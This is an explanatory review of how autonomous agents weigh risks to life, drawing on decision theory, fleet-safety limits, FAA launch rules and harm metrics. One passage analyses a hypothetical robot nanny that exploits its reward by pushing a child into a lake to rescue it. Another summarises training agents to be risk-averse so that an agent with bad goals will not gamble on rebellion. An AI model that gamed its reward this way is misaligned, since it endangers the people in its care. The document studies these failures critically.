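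Thoma doesn't choose between users and designers. Siding with users can mean more deaths in total, while siding with designers gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Sharing responsibility doesn't help, because users and designers would still have to agree on whether they were deciding one case or 100,000.

The user's claim to have the agent follow their own attitude to risk seems much weaker when the risk falls on other people. A cautious investor can fairly ask for a cautious assistant, but a pedestrian never agreed to the car owner's attitude to risk. The user's and designer's perspectives may also be closer than Thoma's cases suggest, because she assumes that the risks are independent. A designer whose cars could all fail together has reason to be cautious too, though about fleet-wide faults rather than individual lane changes.

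### Matching agents to their users

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider the same choice for AI agents more broadly. A proxy agent copies its user's risk attitude, as a personal assistant might. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool chooses or tightly limits its risk attitude, and users pick from a menu.

The case for proxies begins with the fact that most people are risk averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people chose between a lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and one paying $3.85 or $0.10 as the odds of the higher prize in each improved. Depending on the stakes, 56% to 81% kept choosing the safer lottery after the other had a higher average payoff. If people care about how an agent takes risks for them, and not only about the results, then an agent that bets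 their savings recklessly wrongs them even if the bet pays off.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers publish records for agents similar to those for investment funds. In one broker's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. A travel assistant's record, for example, could list the share of flights missed and the average wait at the airport.

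An agent that copies its user's attitude to risk can become reckless about one outcome because it is cautious about another. If the user hates being late, for example, a self-driving car might go 30 mph over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Developers also share responsibility for what their agents do, so Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers have good reason to restrict the range of risk attitudes they offer.

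When the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak has proposed choosing as if for the most cautious reasonable person. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and make everyone late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also harms people by depriving them of chances they would have wanted. Their objection works well for savings, where both the loss and the missed gain are money. At a hidden crossing, excessive caution mostly causes a delay of seconds, so Buchak's default seems right there. It is less clearly right for the rescue centre, where caution leads to more deaths.

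A proxy would also need a reliable measure of its user's attitude to risk, but such measurements vary with the method and setting. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* that developers must be able to measure, audit and adjust an assistant's risk aversion so that it doesn't nudge users towards risky decisions.

Later work shows that developers can train a risk attitude into a language model, though not very precisely. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, want agents to be cautious about gaining resources for themselves, so that an agent with bad goals would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on rebellion. Their target is a utility of

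u(x) = −e<sup>−0.01x</sup>

for x dollars. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth about $38, so the agent should take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. They wrote short descriptions of such a character and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their instructions.

The training made the models more cautious about money. In the two Gemma models, where the effect was clearest, this caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time but more weakly to choices about lives saved. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent trained to be careful with money will be equally careful with lives, and has to test each separately. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question where an agent with the target level of caution would be almost indifferent between the options. After training, all four models also had a stronger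 preference for quick rewards.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

An agent whose utility is linear in deaths multiplies the number of deaths in a disaster by its probability, however small. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss is eight deaths, so the agent would let seven people die to avoid that risk.

This leaves the agent open to what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an astronomical loss unless the agent hands over something small. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and a stranger who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to wipe out the paperclips in it. The AI gives in even if it thinks the threat has a one-in-a-trillion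 chance of being real. A similar problem can arise when an agent is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), a rescue robot averages how several theories rate its options, and a theory it considers very unlikely determines its choice because the stakes under that theory are so large.

Making an agent more cautious about large losses of life tends to give tiny chances of catastrophe even more weight in its decisions. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, but if the utility of n deaths is −n², it is as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Capping the total loss would help, but with a cap set at a million deaths, the agent would treat a disaster that killed a billion people as no worse than one that killed a million.

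Another fix is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. The car would then drive past the hidden crossing at a 0.9-in-a-million risk of death. If a death is valued at $13 million, the expected loss is $11.70, while the time saved is worth about six cents. Over a billion such passes, the car would kill about 900 people. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how the designer divides up the journey. A trip with a one-in-100,000 risk of death is above the cut-off, but if the trip is divided into 100 equal stretches, each has a risk of one in ten million and is ignored.

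Value at risk ignores the tail in a similar way. At the 5% level, it scores the substation gamble at zero deaths, because disaster is less likely than 5%. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot using the 30% level accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion, when its other plan never costs more than three, because doing so lowers its score from 2 to 1.99. (A fixed limit on the probability of a crash likewise ignores how bad the crash would be.)

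In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) looks for a less arbitrary way to decide when an agent may ignore small chances. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that when an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world will contain anyway, many gambles with a higher expected value also dominate their alternatives, so the agent should take them. Gambles that depend on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff don't dominate their alternatives, so the agent may decline them. This explains why it could be rational to refuse Pascal's mugger but accept ordinary good bets. However, it doesn't provide a cut-off that a designer could program into an autonomous car.

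An agent also has little reason to trust its own estimate of a one-in-a-trillion risk. As a rough statistical rule, n trials without a disaster give 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. Confirming a risk as low as one in a trillion would therefore take about three trillion trials. Without that many trials, the estimate depends on a model, which may be wrong. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is one in a million, this alone adds a risk of one in a billion, a thousand times the model's estimate. The agent may not even know which action is riskier, since a stranger who demands money and threatens billions of people might carry out the threat after being paid.

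Predictions about small risks that recur often can be checked against experience, unlike a one-in-a-trillion chance of human extinction. If a fleet passes ten billion hidden crossings a year, with an average four-in-a-billion chance of killing someone at each, it will kill about 40 people a year, and its operators can compare that prediction with the actual number of deaths.

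## Should avoiding deaths be a penalty, a limit or a higher rank?

A designer can protect life by putting a penalty for a death into the agent's utility function, by setting a fixed limit on risk, or by ranking safety above the task, so that no amount of task value makes up for extra risk. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies, each of which gets a certain amount of work done in a day and carries some chance of killing a person.

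| Policy | Task value | Risk of a death |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 in a million |
| B | 90 | 5 in ten million |
| C | 50 | 1 in ten million |

If a death costs L units of task value, A and B tie when A's 10 extra units equal the cost of its extra risk:

10 = L × 5/10,000,000, so L = 20 million

B and C tie when 40 = L × 4/10,000,000, which gives L = 100 million. The robot therefore follows A if L is below 20 million, B if L is between 20 million and 100 million, and C if L is between 100 million and 500 million. Above 500 million, C scores less than zero, so the robot does better by staying in its depot.

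A limit of 5 in ten million rules out A, and B is the more valuable of the two remaining policies. Lexical priority selects C, which has the lowest risk. If staying in the depot is also an option and harms nobody, lexical priority keeps the robot there permanently.

### The price inside a limit

A designer who sets the limit never assigns a penalty to a death, but the robot behaves as if that penalty were between 20 million and 100 million units. A more general method finds the equivalent penalties for agents that make a sequence of decisions.

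The method starts from a constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each step has both a reward and a separate cost. Here the reward is task value and the cost counts deaths. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest R(π) that satisfies

D(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward, D(π) is the expected number of deaths and d is the limit. A program can solve this by replacing the limit with a price λ, the multiplier, and maximising

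R(π) − λ[D(π) − d]

The program raises λ while the policy's risk is above the limit and lowers it while the risk is below, but never below zero. With λ at 0, the robot picks A, whose risk is twice the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 20 million, the robot switches to B. The risk then equals the limit, and λ stops changing.

The value of λ at the solution is the shadow price, the value per unit of risk that the limit implies. It is also the task value the agent would gain per unit of added risk if the limit were slightly looser. Suppose the limit is 3 in ten million and the robot may choose its policy at random each morning. Following B on half the days and C on the other half gives an average risk of 3 in ten million and an average value of 70. Each extra one in ten million of permitted risk would allow more days of B and add 10 units, so the shadow price is 100 million per death. If the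 limit were between 5 in ten million and one in a million, the robot would mix A with B, and the same loosening would add only 2 units, so the shadow price would be 20 million. The two ranges meet at a limit of exactly 5 in ten million, where any shadow price from 20 million to 100 million is consistent with the limit. If the limit is looser than one in a million, A already meets it and the shadow price is zero.

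Some policies meet a limit but aren't the best choice under any penalty per death. Suppose B were worth 70 instead of 90. A would beat it whenever the penalty was below 60 million, and C would beat it whenever the penalty was above 50 million, so at least one of them would always be better than B. A limit of 5 in ten million would still select B if the robot had to use the same policy every day. If it could alternate, it would do better to follow A on four days in nine and C on the rest, which gives about 72 units at the same average risk. But on the A days, people near the robot would face twice the risk the limit allows. A designer who thinks that unfair can require every day's policy to meet the limit, which a single penalty per death can't do. This still involves a trade-off, because the designer gives up 30 units of A's value for less risk.

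### For and against limits

People can agree on a limit without agreeing on the penalty for a death. One council member might set the penalty at 25 million units and another at 90 million, and both would accept a limit that selects B. They can debate the limit in deaths per million trips, which are easier to picture than a penalty in a reward function. An inspector can also compare a machine's risk with the limit without knowing the value of the machine's work.

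A limit also prevents a robot from taking more risk with people's lives when its task becomes more valuable. Suppose demand for deliveries rises and every task value doubles. A robot with a penalty of 30 million per death switches from B to A, because A's advantage is now 20 units and the penalty for the extra risk is still only 15. A robot with the limit still chooses B. Under a penalty, a company could make its robots more dangerous just by raising the reward for each parcel.

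The main drawback of a limit is that the agent ignores risk below it. With a limit of 5 in ten million, the robot would raise the risk of a death from one in ten million to 5 in ten million to gain one unit of task value. A penalty of 50 million units per death would subtract 20 units for that extra risk. The robot would also reject a policy worth 1,000 units because its risk was 5.1 in ten million. Designers can fix the main drawback by keeping a penalty for risks below the limit, but then they still have to decide how many units to subtract per death.

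A uniform limit can also save fewer lives than a uniform penalty for the same loss of value. Suppose that, to meet the same limit, an ambulance gives up 500 million units of value for each death it prevents, and a delivery robot gives up 20 million. A regulator could loosen the ambulance's limit slightly, tighten the robot's by the same amount, and get more value from the two machines with no more deaths. A limit on each trip also doesn't limit the number of trips, so a fleet that doubles its trips doubles its expected deaths even though every trip complies.

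Enforcing a limit requires knowing the risk. An inspector would need about six million trips without a death to be 95% confident that the risk per trip was below 5 in ten million, according to the rule of three, a rough statistical rule for events that haven't happened yet. A new machine has no such record, so the inspector has to rely on the maker's model, as would anyone checking a penalty.

### The legal limit on rocket launches

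The United States uses limits of this kind to license commercial rocket launches. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* allows an operator to launch only if the risk to the public from debris, toxic release and blast waves is within set limits.

| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
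| Staff of neighbouring launch operations, as a whole | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one of those staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |

Aircraft have a separate limit of a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris that could cause a casualty. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. eCFR defines expected casualties as the mean number predicted per flight if the operation were repeated many times, so the public's limit allows an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. That limit covers debris and other hazards together, whereas an earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed 0.00003 expected casualties from debris and capped other hazards separately.

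The limit on each person's risk prevents an operator from meeting the limit on total risk by concentrating that risk on a few people. Without it, the only resident of a farmhouse under the flight path could face the whole one-in-10,000 risk.

The shadow price of the public's limit varies widely between launches. At $13 million per casualty, the expected harm from a launch exactly at the limit is $1,300. If an operator calculates 0.00015 expected casualties in today's wind and spends $100,000 to wait a day until the figure falls to 0.0001, it pays $2 billion per expected casualty avoided. An operator whose launch is at half the limit has no reason under this rule to spend even $100 to reduce the risk further. These costs are invented, but any fixed limit on such different launches will produce a wide range of prices. A defender of the limit can answer that people under the flight path gain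 little from the launch and never agreed to the risk, so they are entitled to a ceiling whatever it costs the operator.

An average can also be low when one possible failure would be disastrous. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of causing 100 casualties adds only 0.0001 expected casualties, so a launch with no other risk would just meet the limit. The regulations therefore also use conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens, which is 100 in this example. For each phase of flight, the operator must either keep this number at or below 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, show that the vehicle is reliable enough, or be ready to abort the flight. Like conditional value at risk, this measure treats bad cases separately, but it doesn't account for how unlikely they are.

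Under earlier rules, every guided expendable rocket needed a highly reliable system for ending its flight, according to *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort IAC Washington*, which describes the proposal behind the present rules. Now the system an operator needs depends on how many casualties a failure could cause.

Aborting a flight usually means destroying the rocket before it can reach people. The safety system must abort the flight when valid, real-time data show that the rocket has crossed a flight safety limit, such as a boundary on where its debris could land. It must also abort if further flight could break a limit and the rocket is nearing a condition that could disable the safety system. A person may be part of the system, but on many rockets an onboard computer makes the check and sends the command.

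Engineers weighed the loss of the rocket against possible deaths before launch, when they drew the boundaries, so the computer doesn't have to do it in flight. They had to allow for the delay between a violation and the abort, and for the chance that the safety system would fail. They also had to avoid boundaries that would trigger an abort more dangerous to the public than flying on, for example by dropping debris on a town that the rocket would otherwise have cleared. ACAS X, by contrast, compares the penalties for different actions during the flight.

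Even a published limit can be ambiguous. The regulations require flight safety limits to keep conditional expected casualties from a rocket going off course to 0.01 or less, whether they result from an abort or from flight outside the limits of a useful mission. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that some applicants thought this required two calculations and others only one. Suppose that after some failure the abort works 90% of the time, with 0.002 expected casualties, and the other 10% of the time the rocket flies on, with 0.05 expected casualties. The average of 0.0068 is within the limit, but the 0.05 for flying on exceeds it. In November 2026 the FAA proposed requiring a single averaged figure, which would let the operator in this example pass.

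Another of the November proposals would let operators switch off the ability to abort for one phase of flight and restore it for a later one. A third covers vehicles whose orbits decay naturally. Operators could show that such a vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to injure several people at once, instead of calculating conditional casualties. The FAA estimates that this would save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. None of the three is in force, and the agency is taking comments until 9 December. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

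Regulators can also give up a limit when it becomes expensive. Head (2026) reports in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* that the FAA has dropped a rolling limit on the risk to aircraft as launches become more frequent. A limit on accumulated risk gets harder to meet with every extra launch, so its shadow price rises. Stating the limit openly let outsiders see that the accepted risk had gone up, though it didn't prevent the change.

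### Ranking safety first

Under strict lexical priority, as in the library example, even a tiny difference in the higher good decides the choice. Thresholded lexicographic ordering is a milder version. The agent first tries to bring safety up to a set level, then picks the option with the most task value among those that reach it. With the level at 5 in ten million, the delivery robot follows B, just as it does under a limit. If no policy reaches the level, the robot takes the safest one available, whereas a limit alone would leave it with no permitted action.

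This ordering can leave an agent stuck while it is learning. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes a test in which an agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops one. An agent holding two bottles may find that any move towards the destination is too likely to cause a drop, and that it can't put a bottle down either. It then does nothing useful until it has learned more.

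Smith and colleagues propose a compromise based on maximin, the rule of judging an option only by its worst-scoring objective. Their soft maximin still counts the other objectives, but less. For each objective, the agent takes its estimate x of the total it will get and transforms it:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e<sup>−x</sup> otherwise

It then adds up the results and picks the action with the highest sum. Each further unit of gain adds less to the sum, and each further unit of loss subtracts more. A high enough task score can make up for any safety loss, but the function comes close to ruling this out when the loss is large. It takes a task score of about 4.6 to offset a safety score of −1, about 594 to offset −2, and about 194 million to offset −3.

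Unlike trade-offs under expected utility, these trade-offs change when every score is multiplied by the same number. If an action scores 5 on the task and −1 on safety, its transformed scores add up to about 0.07, so it beats doing nothing, which scores 0. If both scores double to 10 and −2, the sum is about −4 and the agent does nothing. The table shows an equally strong effect on the delivery robot when task values stay the same and only the unit for counting expected deaths changes.

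| Unit of risk | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 4.62 | 4.51 | 3.93 | A |
| One millionth of a death | 2.90 | 3.86 | 3.83 | B |
| One ten-millionth of a death | −22,021 | −143 | 2.21 | C |

A designer who picks the unit therefore also picks the trade-off, perhaps without noticing. An earlier version of the work, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), suggests multiplying each objective by a scaling factor that a person sets or the agent learns. That factor would largely determine how much of one objective the agent gives up for another.

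They tested the method in four small grid worlds. Two involve carrying bottles, which break in one version and can be picked up again in the other. In the Doors task, the agent can take a short cut through doors that it should close afterwards. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push jams the box permanently in a corner. The agent got one reward for doing the task and another for avoiding side effects, and the researchers scored it on a measure it couldn't see. Each agent learned for 5,000 runs and then did 100 more, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In this table, "plain sum" means an agent that adds the two rewards without transforming them.

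| Task | Stage | Soft maximin | Thresholded ordering | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | During learning | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| | After learning | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Unbreakable bottles | During learning | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| | After learning | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | During learning | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| | After learning | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
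| Sokoban | During learning | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| | After learning | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

Soft maximin did better than the thresholded ordering during learning on three of the four tasks, though only the gap for breakable bottles is large. Smith and colleagues think the agent benefited from always getting some feedback on both objectives. When they rounded the side-effect values into coarser steps, the agent's learning score on breakable bottles fell from 6.61 to 4.08, and then to 1.39 with the coarsest steps.

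The Sokoban result is more worrying for protecting life, because the agent can't undo the harm of jamming the box. The paper's abstract says that soft maximin matched the thresholded ordering's optimal performance after learning, but in Sokoban soft maximin scored 4.36 and the thresholded ordering scored 40. Multiplying the side-effect penalty by ten raised soft maximin's score to 40. Its low score was therefore at least partly due to the units, and a designer would have had to know the right ones in advance. The thresholded agent had an advantage because its threshold was tuned to the original rewards. When the researchers cut the side-effect penalty to a tenth, it scored −4 in Sokoban.

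Another test shows why someone might still want a soft rule for an agent such as an ambulance dispatcher, which should respond to large benefits as well as protect every objective. The agent in the test had to keep up its supplies of food and water, and could also collect gold. With an older function, which levels off completely for large gains, it spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, even when gold was worth 16 times as much per step as food. With soft maximin, it spent 258 steps on gold and ended up with only slightly less food and water.

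### Agents that follow rules

Some agents pursue goals without maximising anything. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Louise Dennis, who also worked on the library example, points out that a goal in AI planning is usually a state of the world that the agent either brings about or doesn't. Such an agent might aim for enough paper clips, whereas a utility maximiser would aim for as many as possible. Dennis adds that an agent short of time may do better to take a good enough action quickly than to search for the best one.

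A goal of this kind lets an agent choose the safest option that achieves it. If the delivery robot's goal is to do at least 80 units of work, A and B both achieve it, and the robot can choose B because it is safer. If 45 units are enough, it can choose C. This reverses the earlier limit by setting a minimum for the task and then minimizing risk. The goal of 80 implies the same trade-off as before, between 20 million and 100 million units per death, but a modest goal gives the robot no reason to take extra risks for extra work.

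Agents can also follow rules that outrank any reward. Dennis describes an ethical governor that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. It can veto a target if choosing it would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. A later design can also have the planning program evaluate options it had left out. Other researchers have had an agent learn two reward functions, one for its goal and one for ethical constraints, and then mediate between them.

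Dennis acknowledges the argument that all these methods only approximate a complicated utility function with several objectives. Even if that is true, it doesn't help an engineer who can't write the function down. A rule against firing on a hospital is easier to write and check than a set of weights that always produces the same behaviour. The argument is stronger when the rules conflict, because the engineer then has to decide how much each one matters.

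Dennis mentions care robots as a case where people's autonomy, dignity, safety and privacy interact. Suppose a man has locked the bathroom door and told his robot not to come in, and the robot then hears a thud. One rule forbids it to enter and another forbids it to leave an injured person alone. A governor that vetoes every action that might break a rule would veto both entering and staying outside. A better planner might find a way around the conflict, such as calling through the door. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when it has been too cautious to take the action that scores highest on a plain sum and has no other usable plan.

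If nobody answers, the robot needs a way to choose between the rules. If safety ranks above privacy, it would open the door at even a faint noise. If privacy ranks higher, it would stay outside even after hearing a loud fall. Its designers could instead have it enter once the chance of a serious injury passes a threshold. If they set the threshold at 2%, and going in would prevent the harm, they have treated leaving an injured man alone as 50 times as bad as walking in on him.

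## What does a single utility function leave out?

A care robot that weighs a serious injury against an intrusion considers only outcomes. Most people would also want to know whether the robot caused the injury, perhaps by spilling the water that someone slipped on. Some critics also object that utility functions ignore who bears a risk, or that no single ranking can be right when outcomes involve different numbers of people.

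### A robot rewarded for rescues

Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny whose utility is high after it saves a child from drowning, slightly negative if the child gets wet, and zero if nothing happens. If the robot is confident that it can rescue the child, it gets the most utility by pushing the child into a lake and then carrying out the rescue.

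In their worked version, a baby in the water has a utility of −0.2 and a rescued baby has a utility of 0.5. A robot that adds these up gains 0.3 each time it pushes the baby in and pulls it out, and it can go on doing so all afternoon. A penalty for drowning doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose a dry baby counts as 0, a drowned one as −1 (the lowest value on their scale), and a rescue fails with probability p. One push then has an expected utility of

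−0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − p) − p = 0.3 − 1.5p

The robot pushes the baby in whenever the chance of a drowning is below 20%. If drowning were a million times worse, the robot would still do it at any risk below about three in ten million.

The natural reply is to give utilities to whole histories instead of single situations. "The baby fell in and the robot saved it" can then have a higher utility than "the robot pushed the baby in and saved it". The four axioms allow this because an outcome can include how it came about.

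The reply works in principle, but nobody can score histories one at a time, because four possible situations over 20 steps give more than a trillion sequences. A designer needs a rule that calculates a history's score from its situations, and Yun and colleagues compare three. The first takes the average utility. The second, the blame rule, adds up the negative utilities, leaving out the starting situation, and divides the total by the number of bad situations, including the start. The third is like the blame rule but gives a bad situation less weight each time it recurs. In every row of this table, the baby starts in the water.

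| What the robot does | Plain sum | Average | Blame | Blame, less for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the baby | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues it, pushes it back in, rescues it again | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Leaves it in the water and goes home | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

With the average, a second push doesn't change the robot's score. The robot would still push in a dry child, since 0, −0.2 and 0.5 average 0.1, which is higher than the 0 for leaving the child alone. The two blame rules correctly rank a history with the extra push below one with a single rescue. But they give no credit for rescuing anyone, so a history that stops with the child in the water scores the same as one in which the robot saves the child. Counting each further moment in the water as a new bad situation would help.

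Yun and colleagues list nine possible requirements for a rule. No rule can meet all nine, because one requires a history with a single situation to score zero and another requires it to score that situation's utility. All three rules also fail a requirement that each further loss count for more than the last. Another requirement, that repeating the same events matter less each time, conflicts with this one when the same loss is repeated.

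The blame rule has a worse problem. Because it divides by the number of bad situations, a second harmful act can improve a robot's score. Suppose a robot starts from a neutral situation and does one terrible thing, with a utility of −0.9. Its score is −0.9. If it then does something slightly bad, with a utility of −0.1, its score rises to −1.0 divided by two, or −0.5. Yun and colleagues say that later events can never make up for a loss under this rule, but their formula allows this case.

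A simpler way to stop the cycle is to use potentials, as some driving rewards do. If the robot's reward is the change in the value of the baby's situation, the robot loses 0.7 for a push and gains 0.7 for a rescue. These cancel, so any small penalty for moving makes the total negative. However, this reward doesn't count pushing a baby in and pulling it out as a wrong. To count it as one, the designer has to define what it means for the robot to have harmed someone.

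### Harm compared with a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm by comparison with a default, which is roughly the utility a person could normally expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than the default and worse than an alternative action would have produced. The amount of harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u(o) is the utility of what happened, u(o′) is the utility under the alternative, and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest of these amounts.

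In one of their examples, a restaurant bill comes to $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. A diner with only $5 in cash does no harm by leaving $5, because she couldn't have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04. A diner with $30 does no harm by leaving $20, although $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

In another example, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000.

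| | At the limit | At 80% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal crash | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected utility | about 0 | about 0.4 |
| Expected harm, default 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Expected harm, default 0.9 | about 0.5 | 0 |

The amounts differ because half of the fatal crashes at the limit would have happened at the lower speed too. Expected utility counts these crashes, whereas expected harm leaves them out because the choice of speed didn't cause them. Both measures still favour the slower car. In the example, most people still want a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing the risks. Beckers and colleagues can match that preference only by weighting probabilities, which here means treating a one-in-two-million chance as zero. A manufacturer that did the same would accept about 500 more deaths per billion trips.

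Minimising expected harm and maximising expected utility can favour different treatments. Suppose a patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either cures her completely (utility 1) or, with probability p, kills her (utility 0). The operation has the higher expected utility whenever p is below 50%. But if she is used to life on the medicine, so that harm is measured against a default of 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and colleagues consider it sensible to refuse the gamble when a good enough option is certain. However, the medicine does less harm however small p is, so an agent that only minimised harm would refuse a nearly certain cure because of a one-in-a-million risk of death.

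An agent could treat harm as one consideration among several. Richens, Beard and Thompson subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Beckers and colleagues, who define harm differently, criticise their definition. Richens, Beard and Thompson discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, even though 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

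Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with doing nothing. Treatment 1 harms nobody by that measure, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options with one another and take a cure as the default. If the treatments' effects are independent, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but whom Treatment 2 would have cured, and Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills. Beckers and colleagues object that if doing nothing is the default, a doctor who never treats anyone harms nobody. But the whole formula also counts benefits. Treatment 2 raises survival by 30 percentage points and harms 10% of patients, so a doctor who used the formula would choose it over no treatment unless λ, the weight on harm, was above 3.

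A defender of utility functions can therefore include harm and keep a single number. One difficulty is that, under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the harm an action does depends on what else the agent could have done. If Treatment 2 didn't exist, Treatment 1 would harm nobody, because the patients it fails would have died anyway. So a description of the outcome would have to include the agent's other options.

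The choice of default also settles the hardest cases. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They take everyone's current state of health as the default, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This result depends on the patients' default including dying soon. If everyone's default is staying alive, leaving Billy alone harms five people and killing him harms one. Likewise, the designer of a car with failing brakes would have to decide whether the people in its path count as safe by default.

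Harm is also hard to measure. A medical trial measures a drug's net effect on survival, which is the share of patients it saves minus the share it kills. A drug that saves 30% and kills 10% can have the same net effect as one that saves 20% and kills nobody.

### Who bears the risk

Adding up harms, like adding up deaths, ignores how they are distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under the first policy the victims are random, and under the second they all belong to the same poor minority. Most people would object more to the second, even though the total harm is equal.

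One proposal adds a penalty α to the total harm whenever the average harm in some listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. In this example, the population's average is 0.01, and a group containing only the 1,000 victims has an average of 1. If β is 0.5 and α is 200, a planner would accept up to 200 extra units of harm to avoid the policy that concentrates harm on the victims. The designer must list the groups in advance and can include very small ones to keep the planner from putting all the risk on one person.

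Concentrated risk raises a problem for utility theory itself. Suppose either Ann or Bob has to die, and the two deaths are equally bad. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick Ann. But one person dies either way, so a utility function that depends only on who dies gives both methods the same expected utility. An agent that strictly prefers the coin toss violates the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two equally good options is as good as either of them. The agent can prefer the coin toss and still satisfy the axiom if it treats "Ann dies after a fair draw" and "Ann dies because someone picked her" as different outcomes, which again requires a utility function over histories.

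Designers can instead score the risks directly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a car that generates many possible paths at each moment and estimates every road user's risk on each path. A road user's risk is the highest value that p × H reaches along that path, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1.

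The harm model comes from US crash records and uses speed, mass, collision angle and area of impact. It leaves out age, gender and other personal features, and it doesn't rank death against lifelong injury. So much of the harm falls on people outside the car because they have much less mass than the car. When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change in speed of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car.

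The car considers paths above a maximum acceptable risk only if it has no better kind available. Among acceptable paths, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. The cost for risk is

J<sub>Risk</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>R</sub>

J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk per road user. J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between two road users, so it is zero when everyone's risk is equal. J<sub>M</sub> is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. J<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. (As printed, J<sub>R</sub> is a sum, while J<sub>B</sub> is divided by the number of road users. Unless J<sub>R</sub> is divided in the same way, the car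 could lower its cost by raising a responsible person's risk.)

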